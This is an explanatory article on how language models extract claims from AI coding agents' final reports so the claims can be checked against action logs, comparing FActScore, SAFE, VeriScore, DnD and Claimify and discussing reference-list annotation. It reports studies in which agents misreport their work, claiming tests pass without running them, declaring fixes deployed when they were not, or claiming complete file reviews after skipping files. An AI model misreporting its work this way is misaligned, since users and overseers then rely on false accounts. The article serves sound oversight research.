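# Invented, dropped and distorted claims when language models extract claims from AI agents' reports

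## From an agent's report to a list of claims, and the three errors on the way

An AI agent is a language model that carries out a task by calling tools, for example to open and edit files, run commands or search the web. At the end, it writes its user a message, the agent report, saying what it did, found or achieved. Much of the research on these reports concerns coding agents, whose users often hand over a job, do something else, and come back to read the report. Yang, He and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents*, note that developers often accept the work after reading only the report, and that a later agent continuing the job in a new session may have only the report to rely on.

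Automated checking of a report often starts with a language model, the claim extractor, which turns the report into a list of separate claims. A second program then tests each claim against evidence. Researchers call this method decompose-then-verify, and they used it to fact-check long chatbot answers before they turned to agents. A judge that grades a whole text at once can easily miss one false statement among many true ones, and *Decomposed Entailment for Factuality Checking and Hallucination Detection* (2026) gives this as its reason for separating extraction from verification. But the extractor is also a language model, and it can get the report wrong.

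### From log to verdict

While an agent works, the software around it records each tool call and its result in an action log. The agent then writes its report in whatever words it chooses. The log is the only account of the work that the agent doesn't write, and *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* (Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich, 2026) bases a study of 5,851 real coding sessions on this difference between log and report. The extractor turns the report into a list of claims. A checker, which may be a set of rules or another language model, then compares each claim with the log and labels it supported or unsupported. Some systems combine these verdicts into one. In *Retromorphic Testing with Hierarchical Verification for Hallucination Detection in RAG* (2026), a single unfaithful claim is enough to flag the entire answer.

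The method for checking a claim against the log depends on the type of claim. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich had a model extract 20,641 claims from agents' final messages and sort them by type. About 63% asserted an action, 32% an outcome, and 5% a non-action, meaning something the agent said it had not done. For an action claim that names a file or a command, a simple rule looks for a log entry containing that name. For a non-action claim such as "I did not modify the config," the rule accepts the claim if no entry touches the config. Outcome claims are harder to check because a log of actions seldom confirms an outcome directly. In one session the agent reported "All tests pass," but it had never run the tests. The log contained twelve file reads and commands, and every command was a text search over the test files.

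A checker of this kind works from the wording on the list, so small changes in wording matter. For its mechanical checks, *Evidence-First Agentic Verification* (2026) specifies that a successful check verifies a claim only if the claim states exactly the fact tested. Good checking also cannot make up for bad extraction. *Reasoning-CV* (2025) points out that once the decomposition is wrong, the final verdict can be wrong even if the checker judges every item on the list correctly.

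The extractor should also work without seeing the evidence, because it might otherwise correct the agent's errors. Suppose an agent writes that 14 tests passed when only 13 did. An extractor with access to the log might list "13 tests passed". The checker would confirm that claim and never test the agent's false one. *Retromorphic Testing* therefore gives its extractor only the answer, and the extraction prompt in *Decomposed Entailment for Factuality Checking and Hallucination Detection* asks for claims verbatim, to avoid what the paper calls "silently corrected paraphrases".

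### Whose error is it?

Readers will naturally take an "unsupported" verdict to mean that the agent misreported its work, and often they are right. Yang and colleagues annotated 435 reports by coding agents and found at least one unfaithful claim in 37.24% of them. Some of the errors are almost trivial. One agent added four to-do files to six existing ones and reported that the total had gone from 6 to 14. Others matter more, as when an agent declared a fix deployed and healthy while the old version was still running. In *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users*, Tang, Chen and colleagues (2026) found inaccurate self-reporting in 22.58% of the episodes they studied, all of which involved developers visibly pushing back against an agent.

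An agent can also mislead by leaving something out. In *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026) asked agents to review sets of files and used the tool calls to check whether they had opened every file. In 67.9% of runs, the agents had missed at least one. Of the final responses in those runs, 52.8% claimed a complete review, 27.5% didn't mention the gap, and 19.6% admitted it. It is normal for a report to leave out most of an agent's actions. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich found that the claims in a report referred to about one action in eleven.

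Both faults belong to the agent. The fault measured here is the extractor's, which is to misrepresent what the agent wrote, whether or not what the agent wrote was true. Yang and colleagues call a claim unfaithful when the agent's records contradict it or fail to establish it. Here, an extracted claim is faithful if it matches the agent's report. So if an agent writes "all tests pass" without having run any, the extractor should return "all tests pass", and returning a more accurate claim would be an error.

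In practice, one kind of error can distort the measurement of another. For the figure of one action in eleven, Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich counted an action as reported if an extracted claim matched it, so a claim their extractor dropped would look like an omission by the agent. Such errors probably don't change the overall finding, because the median report yielded only four claims and the median session had 59 actions. Even if the extractor had dropped as many claims as it kept, the resulting eight claims could match at most eight of the 59 actions.

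Yang and colleagues' FaithDetector identifies the checkable claims in a report and compares them with the agent's records. It caught 86.98% of the claims that annotators had marked as unfaithful. A claim counted as caught only if the detector flagged it, so the misses include both claims that it never picked out of the report and claims that it examined and wrongly passed. The published figure doesn't show how many misses were of each kind.

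Checkers also make errors. On 99 claims that Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich coded by hand, their model judge found 67% supported, while the human reading found 36%. Finding out why a verdict was wrong requires examining each stage separately. *LEDGER* (Kim, Miao and Liu, 2026) presents a review tool designed partly for this purpose. The tool keeps the captured records separate from the structure that a model later infers from them, so that a reviewer can tell an agent's error from an error in the tracing.

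### A worked example

The following report is made up. An agent has finished a repair job and writes:

> I fixed the login bug and updated the tests. All 14 tests in the auth module pass. I did not change the database schema. The migration script should work on staging, but I could not run it there.

(The auth module is the part of the program that handles logins. Staging is a copy of the live system used for testing.) A careful reader would find six claims in this text. These are the reference claims, the claims the text contains according to people or a procedure that people have checked. The extractor returns five.

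| Reference claim | What the extractor returned | Score |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The agent fixed the login bug | The agent fixed the login bug | Faithful |
| The agent updated the tests | The agent updated the tests | Faithful |
| All 14 tests in the auth module pass | All tests pass | Distorted (scope lost) |
| The agent did not change the database schema | Nothing | Dropped |
| The migration script should work on staging | The migration script works on staging | Distorted (hedge lost) |
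| The agent could not run the script on staging | Nothing | Dropped |
| None | The agent ran the full test suite | Invented |

An invented claim corresponds to no statement in the report. A dropped claim is in the report, but no extracted claim captures it. A distorted claim comes from a real statement in the report but means something different when read alone. Of the five extracted claims, two are faithful, two are distorted and one is invented. Two of the six reference claims are missing. The invention and distortion rates are shares of the claims the extractor returned (one in five and two in five), while the dropping rate is a share of the claims it should have returned (two in six).

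Two of these scores are open to argument. A scorer could call "the agent ran the full test suite" a distortion of the sentence about the 14 tests, since passing tests imply that something ran them. It counts as invented here because the agent said nothing about running a suite. A scorer could also decide that "all tests pass" doesn't capture the reference claim about the auth module at all, and count that claim as dropped as well as distorted. Treating the staging claim the same way would bring the dropped total to four. Either convention is workable, but a published rate means little unless the reader knows which one was used.

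Now suppose the report is honest, and the log shows a run of the 14 auth tests but no command on staging. A competent checker will find no support for three of the five extracted claims, and the agent made none of the three. They also look just like overstatements an agent might really make. In Yang and colleagues' collection of 339 unfaithful claims, 69.3% overstated what the work had accomplished, typically by claiming more scope or certainty than the records supported. An extractor that strips "in the auth module" and "should" turns careful prose into claims of this sort. Dropping the last clause also removes an admission of the kind that Smyth and colleagues found in only a fifth of incomplete runs.

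Real extractors make these mistakes, though not always all of them. Microsoft's *Claimify*, a blog post about an extraction method of that name, gives examples from GPT-4o, now an old model, which was given a simple prompt to extract claims from a chatbot's overview of emerging markets. The overview said that, according to the U.N., contaminated water had made many residents of a Libyan city ill. The extractor turned this into a claim that the U.N. had found contaminated water there, which is a different finding. It also dropped a remark that some forecasters expected even higher inflation in Argentina. By contrast, *VetScore* (2026), a study of veterinary question-answering, reports a hand check of 120 text segments that found no invented or omitted claims. Eleven segments had other problems: five had drifted slightly in meaning, three were incompletely split, two kept an unresolved reference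 such as a pronoun, and one yielded an uninformative claim. Agents' reports are a different sort of text, and the early signs there are less encouraging. When Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich checked extraction from agents' stated plans, 33 of 171 extracted items were not in the text.

### Three tests

Metropolitansky and Larson (2025), in *Towards Effective Extraction and Evaluation of Factual Claims*, propose judging an extractor on entailment, coverage and decontextualization. Their paper is about chatbot answers, but the definitions also apply to agent reports.

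One text entails another if the truth of the first guarantees the truth of the second. Here the report must entail the claim. This test is mainly meant to catch invented claims, and it catches the one in the example, because every sentence of the report could be true even if the agent ran only a single test module. It also catches both distorted claims, because fourteen auth tests can pass while a test elsewhere fails, and a script that "should work" may still crash. The test cannot detect dropped claims. An extractor that returned only "the agent fixed the login bug" would score 100% on entailment even if it left out five-sixths of the report.

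Coverage is checked in the other direction, from the report to the list. Metropolitansky and Larson require the claims to capture all the verifiable information in the text and to leave out what nobody could verify, such as an agent's opinion that the code now reads better. The first half of that requirement is the test for dropped claims. In an earlier paper, *WiCE* (2023), annotators judged whether the split-up sentences conveyed the original correctly, and then whether they covered all of it. The result of a coverage test depends on the unit it counts. The last sentence of the example report has two elements, or distinct pieces of information: an expectation about the script and an admission that the agent could not run it. That sentence would pass a test that only checks whether the extractor found something in each sentence, but checking each element would show that the admission is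 missing.

Decontextualization means rewriting a claim so that a reader can understand it without further context and it still means what it meant in its original context. Metropolitansky and Larson trace this usual definition to Choi and colleagues (2021). It serves as the test for distorted claims, because some distortions pass the entailment test. Microsoft's post gives the example of a sentence about the World Trade Organization's history of supporting trade barriers when member countries break their obligations. "The World Trade Organization has supported trade barriers" follows from that sentence, but a fact-checker would probably mark it false because there is so much evidence that the organization works to reduce barriers.

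The same thing can happen to an agent's report. If an agent writes that a plugin passed its start-up test against a mock client (a stand-in for the real service), the claim "the plugin passed its start-up test" strictly follows, but most readers would take it to mean that the plugin starts. Yang and colleagues describe a plugin that passed such a test and then hung as soon as the user tried it. How much context a claim needs is partly a matter of taste, so Metropolitansky and Larson count missing context as a fault only when restoring it would change the verdict.

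## How FActScore, SAFE, VeriScore and Claimify extract claims

The errors an extractor tends to make depend largely on how much surrounding text the model reads with each sentence and on how it handles a sentence that contains nothing to check. The five methods below all work sentence by sentence but differ on both points. They were designed to check biographies and chatbot answers against Wikipedia or web searches, so applying one to an agent's report goes beyond its original use.

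| Method | What the model reads besides the sentence | Result for a sentence with nothing to check | Error the design invites |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| FActScore (2023) | Nothing | Claims anyway | Forced claims, lost context |
| SAFE (2024) | Nothing when splitting, the whole answer when rewriting | Claims anyway, though a later filter may remove them | Details imported from distant text |
| VeriScore (2024) | The question, up to three sentences before and one after | No claims | Over-strict filtering |
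| DnD (2024) | The paragraph | Claims anyway | Forced claims |
| Claimify (2025) | The question, up to five sentences before and, in the first stage, five after | No claims | Silence on ambiguous sentences |

The entries for SAFE and DnD rely on Metropolitansky and Larson, who re-ran both methods to compare them with their own, Claimify.

### Splitting each sentence on its own

*FActScore* (Min, Krishna and colleagues, 2023) scores biographies written by language models. About 40% of the sentences in ChatGPT's biographies mixed supported and unsupported information, so judging whole sentences would have been too crude. The method instead splits each biography into atomic facts, which are short sentences that each convey one piece of information. A biography's score is the fraction of its extracted atomic facts that Wikipedia supports, so any claim the extractor invents or drops can change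 the score.

To produce the list, a program splits the biography into sentences and sends each one separately to InstructGPT, an OpenAI model from 2022. Each prompt consists of eight worked examples, all about people, followed by the new sentence. ChatGPT's biographies averaged about eight sentences and 35 facts.

The model is given only one sentence, so it can't resolve a pronoun like "he" and leaves it in place. This does little harm in FActScore, because the checker is given the person's name and looks up every fact in that person's Wikipedia article. It would matter more for an agent's report that discusses ten files, where "it now compiles" could refer to any of them.

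None of FActScore's eight examples shows the model that a sentence can yield no facts. Song, Kim and Iyyer (2024), in *VERISCORE*, object that FActScore extracts everything, including statements nobody could check. One of the eight examples turns "a successful producer and engineer" into the separate fact "He is successful." FActScore would probably also extract an agent's closing remark that the code is now much cleaner, and the checker would find no support for it in the log.

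Splitting can also change what a sentence means. In another worked example in the prompt, the source sentence describes the astronaut Michael Collins as the back-up Command Module Pilot for the Gemini 7 mission, but one of the facts listed under it is "He served as the Command Module Pilot for the Gemini 7 mission." Dropping "back-up" distorts the claim, yet the prompt presents the result as a correct answer. An extractor that follows this example could also turn "a trial run of the deployment" into "a run of the deployment".

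Some statements can't be split without losing meaning. Song and colleagues cite a sentence saying that a championship win solidified Chuck Norris's reputation as a martial artist. The win and the reputation can each become a short claim, but confirming both doesn't confirm that the win solidified the reputation. Agents' reports contain many statements like this. If an agent writes that raising the timeout fixed a flaky test (one that fails now and then for no clear reason), the log may show a higher timeout and a passing test without showing that the higher timeout made the test pass.

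### Putting the context back

SAFE (Search-Augmented Factuality Evaluator), a 2024 method by Wei and colleagues, checks claims with Google Search. According to Song and colleagues, SAFE reuses FActScore's prompt with a short task description in front, and then sends each claim back to the model to replace vague references, using the entire answer as context. Without this step, SAFE could end up searching for "He was a director", which doesn't identify the person. Finally, the model decides whether each claim is relevant enough to check.

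Seeing the whole answer helps the model resolve a pronoun that refers to something several paragraphs back, but it also gives the model more ways to go wrong. For example, an agent might describe two migration scripts, only one of which it ran, and end with "it finished without errors." If the rewriting step replaced "it" with the wrong script's name, the result would be a complete, specific claim about a script the agent never ran. A checker couldn't detect this mistake from the claim's wording, but could see that a claim with an unresolved "it" was incomplete.

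Added context can also change what the checker tests. *DnDScore* (Wanner, Van Durme and Dredze, 2024) gives the example of "He was a director," which becomes "Quentin Tarantino was an influential 1930s director" after rewriting. A checker will reject the longer claim because of the date, even though Tarantino is a director.

SAFE's relevance filter can discard relevant claims. When Song and colleagues ran SAFE on five texts, the filter removed 11% of 211 claims, and 58% of the removed claims were relevant. One of these gave the dates when a Sicilian castle was built, in an answer to a question about beautifully decorated castles. The other 42% of the removed claims were tautologies or not claims at all. Five texts is a very small sample, and Song and colleagues were promoting a competing method. Still, if a user asked for a bug fix and the agent's report mentions that it also deleted some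 old backups, a filter based on the user's question might discard the claim about the deletion, which is the one the user most needs to have checked.

DnD, which Wanner and colleagues introduced in the same paper, uses a single model call to split a sentence into short claims and rewrite each one in self-contained form. It returns the two versions as matching lists. Their checker, DnDScore, verifies the short claim and uses the self-contained version only as context, which deals with the Tarantino problem.

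However, the paper's own demonstration includes an error. The source sentence says that Liam Neeson gained recognition in the mid-1990s for his role in *Schindler's List*. One of the claims DnD returned was "The time period of the mid-1990s refers to the years around 1995," which the source does not say. This invented claim is harmless here because it is true, but it would count as a supported fact in the final score. Like SAFE, DnD has no instruction for sentences without factual claims, so the model is still under pressure to produce claims from them.

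### Filtering out what nobody can check

VeriScore responds to forced extraction by limiting extraction to verifiable claims, which Song and colleagues define as descriptions of a single event or state with whatever details, such as time and place, a reader needs to identify it. The model reads a window of text with one sentence marked. It may use the neighbouring sentences to resolve references but should extract claims only from the marked one. The window begins with the question, if there is one. Otherwise, it begins with the paragraph's first sentence if the paragraph has more than five sentences. If the model finds no verifiable claim, it returns "No verifiable claim."

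The claims are longer than FActScore's. In samples of 200 claims each, those extracted from answers to general-knowledge questions averaged 12 words, against 7 for FActScore's biographical claims. Some of the difference comes from the subject matter, but keeping the qualifying details also reduces the chance of dropping a word like "back-up".

But VeriScore's exclusions are a serious problem for agent reports. Its instructions exclude personal experiences, hypotheticals, opinions and advice, and require facts that can be checked against reliable outside sources such as Wikipedia. In one worked example, a woman describes coming home to find her fiancé yelling at a guest, with an open box of cake samples on the table. The answer given is "No verifiable claim." The event is concrete, but it is private and no encyclopedia would record it.

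An agent's report can contain similar first-person accounts of private events, such as "I ran the migration and found two broken rows." A model that followed VeriScore's instructions exactly would exclude this statement, even though the agent's action log can confirm or refute it. Anyone adapting VeriScore for agents would need to rewrite the exclusions so that the agent's own actions count and "verifiable" means verifiable from the log.

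Claimify also begins with a filter, called selection, but this one can trim a sentence instead of rejecting it. The model either finds nothing verifiable, returns only the verifiable parts, or leaves the sentence unchanged. It does this three times for each sentence, and Claimify keeps the sentence only if at least two attempts find something verifiable. In one of Metropolitansky and Larson's examples, selection removes "mind-blowing" from a statement that a neutron star can spin at mind-blowing speeds of up to 600 rotations per second, but keeps the number. It drops "This could revolutionize transplantation, wound healing, organ function and lifespan" entirely because "could" makes it speculation.

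Agents hedge in this way. The extractor in the login-bug example turned "should work" into "works," while a selection step like Claimify's would more likely delete the statement. Deletion is usually less harmful when checking a report, because it avoids accusing the agent of an overclaim it didn't make. But a user who wants to know what the agent promised won't find that statement among the extracted claims.

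Extractors may also drop admissions of failure. Metropolitansky and Larson had people label whether sentences contained a factual claim, and later used the labels to grade extractors. Under their guidelines, a sentence about the model's inability to answer, such as a remark that its search found nothing, contains no factual claim. This is reasonable for a chatbot, but in an agent's report, a similar sentence such as "I could not run it there" may be the most important one. A benchmark that followed the same rule might not penalize an extractor for dropping it.

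### Staying silent on ambiguous sentences

Claimify differs most from the other methods in its second stage, disambiguation. The model looks for words whose reference is unclear, such as "they" or "next year," and for sentences whose grammar allows more than one reading. For example, "I fixed and tested the parser and the exporter" could mean that the agent did both things to both components, or that it fixed one and tested the other. The model then judges whether a group of readers, given the question and the preceding sentences, would probably agree on one reading. If so, it rewrites the sentence to make that reading explicit. If not, Claimify labels the sentence "Cannot be disambiguated" and extracts nothing from it.

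Claimify drops a sentence even when only part of it is unclear. In one example, a chatbot cited CNN as saying that solar power emits no greenhouse gas and could dominate the US electricity grid as early as ten years from now. The model couldn't determine what year "now" was, or whether the prediction about the grid came from CNN or from the chatbot. Claimify dropped the whole sentence, including the checkable statement about emissions.

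In the last stage, decomposition, the model splits the remaining sentences into self-contained claims. It puts inferred details in square brackets, as in "John [a celebrity] has called for peace [in the Middle East]," where the bracketed words come from the user's question. The brackets let a checker or a human reviewer see which words weren't in the source sentence. SAFE and VeriScore also add details from the context but don't mark them.

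Skipping an ambiguous sentence in a chatbot's answer means one fewer check. Skipping such sentences in agents' reports could do more harm, because an agent that wrote vaguely would have fewer claims checked than one that wrote precisely, and its report might therefore appear to contain fewer errors. Claimify records the ambiguous sentences it skips, so whoever runs the system can count them and send them to a person. There is no such record of claims that an extractor overlooks.

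Bulleted lists, which are common in agents' reports, pose a related difficulty. Metropolitansky and Larson give the example "Investing in renewable energy sources," which might be a recommendation or something a company has done. The sentence that introduces the list usually makes this clear, but if the list is long, that sentence can fall outside the five-sentence window. Likewise, "Adding retry logic" as the eighth item in an agent's summary could be finished work or a suggestion.

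### One report, three procedures

The made-up report about the login bug shows how far apart the results can be:

> I fixed the login bug and updated the tests. All 14 tests in the auth module pass. I did not change the database schema. The migration script should work on staging, but I could not run it there.

The outputs below illustrate what each procedure could return if a model followed its instructions closely. They don't come from running the software.

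| Reference claim | FActScore-like | VeriScore-like | Claimify-like |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The agent fixed the login bug | I fixed the login bug | Nothing | The agent fixed the login bug |
| The agent updated the tests | I updated the tests | Nothing | The agent updated the tests [for the login code] |
| All 14 tests in the auth module pass | All 14 tests pass. All 14 tests in the auth module pass | All 14 tests in the auth module pass | All 14 tests in the auth module pass |
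| The agent did not change the database schema | I did not change the database schema | Nothing | The agent did not change the database schema |
| The migration script should work on staging | The migration script should work. The migration script should work on staging | Nothing | Nothing |
| The agent could not run the script on staging | I could not run it. I could not run it there | Nothing | The agent could not run the migration script on staging |

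The FActScore-like list has nine claims and touches on all six reference claims, but some of its claims are ambiguous and several overlap. "All 14 tests pass" could refer to the entire project, and a checker can't tell what "it" or "there" means in "I could not run it there". FActScore gives every claim equal weight, so a sentence that splits into more claims counts for more in the score.

The VeriScore-like procedure keeps one claim out of six. It treats the first and third sentences as personal experience and the last as a mixture of hypothesis and personal experience. A more lenient model might keep the statements about the bug and the schema, while a stricter one would return no claims because Wikipedia doesn't cover this project's tests.

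The Claimify-like list looks best because its five claims are all easy to understand. It omits the prediction about the script, which counts as a dropped claim only if the scorer considers predictions verifiable. The bracketed phrase is a guess. The following sentence suggests that the agent meant the tests in the auth module, but Claimify's last two stages don't use later sentences. If two of the three disambiguation attempts had classified "the tests" as unresolvable, Claimify would have dropped the whole first sentence, including the login fix.

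### How the authors tested their extractors

Min and colleagues had annotators review the lists of facts that InstructGPT extracted from roughly 500 biographies of 183 people, written by three AI systems. The annotators split the model's facts in 18% of cases and merged them in 34%. Both corrections change how much each fact contains. The paper gives no rate for facts that InstructGPT invented or left out, so the figures are weak evidence of whether the lists were faithful. The annotators also started from the model's list instead of writing their own, which probably made omissions harder to notice.

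A second group of people then checked the facts against Wikipedia, with instructions to read each fact alongside its original sentence. In the example they received, the sentence says that Marie Curie won a Nobel Prize while she was at the Sorbonne. They were to mark "Marie Curie was in Sorbonne University" as supported only if she was there when she won. This instruction is sensible, but it means the human checkers were restoring context the extractor had removed. FActScore's automatic checker receives the fact and some passages from Wikipedia, without the original sentence. Min and colleagues examined 30 of its wrong verdicts and attributed 7%, or about two, to facts that depended on missing context.

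FActScore's best-known result is an error rate below 2% for its automatic version. This is the difference between the automatic score and the human score for a whole set of biographies, so mistakes in opposite directions cancel out, and a low rate is not evidence of good extraction. For ChatGPT's biographies, the closest automatic estimate was 58.7%, against a human score of 58.3%. Yet the same checker scored only 70.5 out of 100 on F1, a measure that combines missed cases and false alarms, when identifying individual unsupported facts. For that test, Min and colleagues supplied facts that people had already revised, so the result excludes extraction errors.

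Song and colleagues tested extraction more directly. They took 15 passages from each of eight collections, including biographies, history questions, fiction and personal anecdotes, and extracted claims from each passage with both VeriScore and SAFE. They left out SAFE's relevance filter to save time and money. GPT-4 extracted the claims for half of the passages and Claude 3 Opus for the other half. For each passage, three raters chose the list with more verifiable and less unverifiable content. Of the 360 judgements, only 26 favoured SAFE, and 19 of those were hesitant. All three raters agreed on 99 of the 120 passages.

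The raters clearly preferred VeriScore to SAFE, but their preference doesn't give an error rate for either method. They had no list of reference claims, so the test wouldn't show statements that both methods missed. The criterion also favoured VeriScore's way of filtering. For example, the raters faulted SAFE for extracting "My grandpa assembled a TV" because this was personal experience. By that standard, an extractor would lose points for picking "I fixed the login bug" out of an agent's report.

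Song and colleagues also trained a small open model to imitate GPT-4's extractions, which may suit a buyer on a budget. On 300 test items, its output matched GPT-4's exactly 43.7% of the time. Two of the authors compared the remaining 169 pairs by hand and found GPT-4 slightly better overall. The small model sometimes dropped minor words, for example turning a claim about "summarily laying off workers" into one about laying off workers. It also occasionally took claims from text after the marked sentence. The meaning of an agent's report can depend on a word like "partly" or "locally," so dropped words matter more there than the close overall result suggests.

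Wanner and colleagues found that the source sentence supported about 96% of the claims in each of DnD's two lists, but this measure can't detect dropped claims. DnD returned about 36 claims per biography, while a method that only split the sentences returned about 43. These numbers don't show whether DnD dropped content or just produced fewer repeated claims.

Metropolitansky and Larson turned their criteria of entailment, coverage and decontextualization into three automated tests, with a language model as the judge. They used Claimify, VeriScore, SAFE and DnD to extract over 73,000 claims in total from 396 answers by Microsoft's Copilot. Claimify came first or statistically tied for first on all three tests.

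These tests are much more informative than a preference vote because each one measures the rate of a particular fault. But the same two researchers designed the tests and the winning method, and GPT-4o did both the extracting and the judging. The researchers checked samples of the judge's work by hand, but a misreading that the model made consistently in both roles could still go unnoticed. The tests also use Claimify's criteria for what is worth extracting, so Claimify scores better for leaving out predictions and opinions.

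### Old prompts on new models

These results depend on the models used as well as the methods. InstructGPT, GPT-4, Claude 3 Opus, GPT-4o mini and GPT-4o are several generations old, and the published figures can't be assumed to hold for their successors. The methods are easier to update because they consist mostly of prompts that will run on any capable model. *OpenFActScore* (2025), an open-source successor to FActScore, keeps the original two steps of generating atomic facts and validating them. It also keeps the assumptions that every fact deserves equal weight and that nobody could reasonably dispute whether the source supports it.

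A stronger model will probably make fewer slips such as DnD's remark about the mid-1990s, and may be better at working out which script "it" refers to. But it might not make fewer of the errors that follow from the instructions. If a prompt says to ignore personal experiences, a model that follows instructions more reliably might discard more of an agent's report than an older model did.

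## Building the list of claims that should have been found

To count dropped claims, someone has to list the report's claims without relying on the extractor. Researchers usually choose a set of reports, set a written rule for what counts as a claim, and have people extract claims before seeing any system's output. They then match this list against the extractor's and settle disputes. Studies differ widely in how they handle these steps, and the choices can greatly change the error rate.

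### Choosing reports and writing the rule

The sample should include reports on tasks that went badly. An agent that finishes everything has little reason to write "I could not run it there", so reports on successful runs would contain few of the admissions and hedges that extractors tend to mishandle. One remedy is to fix in advance how many reports to take from each type of task and outcome. *FactReview* (Yue, Ouyang and colleagues, 2026) did something similar for a system that checks the claims in research papers, drawing 300 papers from six groups and favouring those whose reviewers had raised more issues. This finds more errors for the same effort, but anyone who wants the error rate in ordinary use has to reweight the results.

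Metropolitansky and Larson published unusually detailed instructions for deciding what counts as a claim. Their annotators looked for statements specific enough that a fact-checker would know what evidence to seek. They ignored whether a statement was true, whether it had a citation and whether it answered the user's question. Metropolitansky and Larson also warned them that a sentence introducing or summing up its neighbours usually contains no claim. This rule suits sentences like "Climate change has had several significant economic effects, such as:", but the summing-up sentence in an agent's report might be "The migration is now complete and working", which can claim more than any of the details before it. If the reference list omits that sentence, an extractor that drops it will not score any lower.

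A rule for agents' reports also has to cover predictions, admissions, repeated statements and things the agent says it didn't do. If the rule excludes predictions, the made-up login-bug report has five reference claims instead of six, because "the migration script should work on staging" no longer counts. The extractor's "The migration script works on staging" then has no counterpart on the list and looks invented, even though it comes from a sentence in the report. Annotators can prevent this by keeping a separate list of the statements the rule excludes.

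Even with detailed instructions, people need practice. Metropolitansky and Larson had three annotators label 6,490 sentences from chatbot answers as containing or not containing a factual claim. They measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha:

alpha = 1 − (observed disagreement ÷ disagreement expected by chance)

An alpha of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means the annotators agreed no more often than random labels would. Alpha was 0.44 in the first practice round and 0.54 in the second, and the annotators discussed their disagreements after each round. It reached 0.72 on the remaining answers, where two people labelled each answer independently. About 63% of the sentences ended up labelled as containing a claim. Two people labelling at random in that proportion would disagree on about 47% of sentences (2 × 0.63 × 0.37), so an alpha of 0.72 means the annotators disagreed on roughly 13%.

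The annotators also marked how confident they were. On the 82% of final-round sentences where both were confident, alpha was 0.86, so they had some idea of which labels were unreliable. Asking for confidence takes almost no effort, and the evaluator can use the answers to decide which sentences to recheck.

One of the two authors was also an annotator and settled disagreements in the final round. This keeps the labels consistent, but it means a designer of Claimify decided the borderline cases on which Claimify was later graded. Yue and colleagues used a third annotator to resolve disagreements about whether a claim held up, which costs more but would be a better approach for comparing competing extractors.

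Labelling a sentence as containing a claim is also easier than writing the claim down. In *Towards Full-Text Scholarly Argument Mining using Entity-Anchored Claim Extraction* (2026), annotators reached an alpha of 0.80 when deciding which of 60 sentences from scientific papers contained a claim. When they identified the parts of each claim, alpha was 0.64 for subjects, 0.65 for objects and only 0.46 for predicates, which say what the subject did or how it relates to the object. The samples were small and the intervals wide. Still, the low agreement on predicates is worrying for agents' reports, because a checker needs to know whether the agent "wrote", "ran" or "verified" a test.

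### People miss claims too

Building a reference list takes less work if a system proposes one and people correct it. Yue and colleagues did this for 60 papers. FactReview's own software proposed the claims, and annotators removed invalid ones, merged duplicates and added missing ones. This produced 7,300 reference claims, or about 122 per paper.

Annotators who start from a system's output may not notice claims missing from it, as with FActScore's lists of facts. The list also reflects choices built into the system, such as how finely it splits a sentence, which could favour that system in a comparison. Any such advantage wasn't enough to put FactReview first. Its F1 score for extraction was 84.3%, compared with 85.1% for Codex and 84.8% for Claude Code, two coding agents working from the same instructions.

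For 36 of the papers, Yue and colleagues also had ten master's and PhD students with reviewing experience extract claims before seeing any system's output. Three students worked on each paper. The researchers then pooled the students' claims with FactReview's and removed duplicates. Adjudicators threw out invalid claims without knowing who or what had extracted them. The students found an average of 68.3% of the claims on the resulting list, and FactReview found 88.1%.

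A reference list written by one of these students would therefore have lacked almost a third of the claims, and an extractor that found the missing ones would have seemed to be inventing them. However, the students accepted only 72.6% of the claims FactReview had added to their own lists.

Human recall is probably better on agents' reports, since most people can keep track of six claims more easily than 122. But the pooled list is also incomplete, because it leaves out claims that neither the students nor FactReview found. Counting those claims would lower both recall figures.

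For agents' reports, a reasonable version of this design would have two people extract claims independently and then pool their lists with the output of every extractor under test. If only one extractor contributed, the list would include the obscure claims that it alone found but omit those that only the others found.

Chausson and Ross (2026), in *Inductive Claims Extraction at Scale*, used Claude Sonnet 5 to extract political and evaluative claims from tweets about the 2020 US election and the 2022 World Cup. The list of claims it should have found came mainly from the first author, who listed the claims in 24 batches of 30 tweets by hand. A second annotator checked the list for six of the batches and confirmed 124 of 125 pairings of a claim with a tweet in the election data and 92 of 97 in the World Cup data. This is good evidence that the listed claims were in the tweets, but not that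 the list was complete, because the second annotator only judged claims already on it. Chausson and Ross acknowledge that another expert might have produced a meaningfully different list.

### Testing the annotators with planted errors

Annotators who approve almost everything will agree with each other, so high agreement can mean that nobody is paying attention. Karimov, Ostarkov and colleagues (2026) used a simple test for this in *Drift Inspector*. Their system uses a language model to extract claimed contributions from the abstracts of research papers. They mixed 44 bad claims that they had prepared into 136 extracted ones. Three of the paper's authors, who did not know about the planted claims, then rated all 180. A good claim had to be faithful to the abstract, understandable on its own, limited to one proposition, and about a contribution of the paper.

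The three raters approved 97.8%, 91.8% and 90.5% of the genuinely extracted claims. Each of the 44 planted claims was rejected by at least two raters, so the high approval rates don't seem to come from carelessness. A language-model judge from a different company than the extractor rejected 43 of the 44 and matched the human majority on 94.5% of items.

This test is well worth copying, but the planted claims must be as hard to spot as real errors. An annotator who catches a claim about the wrong paper might still miss a claim that has dropped the word "should". For agents' reports, the planted claims could include "all tests pass" when the report mentions only one module, or "the fix is deployed" when the agent wrote that it was ready to deploy.

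Planted claims only test whether annotators notice bad items on a list. To test whether they notice missing items, an evaluator could delete some correct claims from a finished list and ask annotators to complete it. The share of deleted claims they restore would roughly estimate the share of natural omissions they catch.

Karimov and colleagues let raters answer "Unsure", and the agreement figure depended on how they handled those answers. They used Fleiss' kappa, which, like alpha, is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement. Kappa was 0.844 when they left out the unsure answers, 0.76 when they counted them as "Bad", and 0.73 when they kept "Unsure" as a third category. All three figures are respectable, but a researcher who chose among them after seeing the results could make the annotation look better than it was.

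### Deciding when two claims match

Once both lists exist, someone has to match the extracted claims to the reference claims. Yue and colleagues set a strict standard for a match. A program finds candidate pairs by similarity of meaning, then a separate step checks whether both claims state the same proposition under the same conditions. A claim with narrower conditions doesn't match a broader one if the conditions missing from the broader claim could change whether it is true. By this standard, "All tests pass" doesn't match "All 14 tests in the auth module pass".

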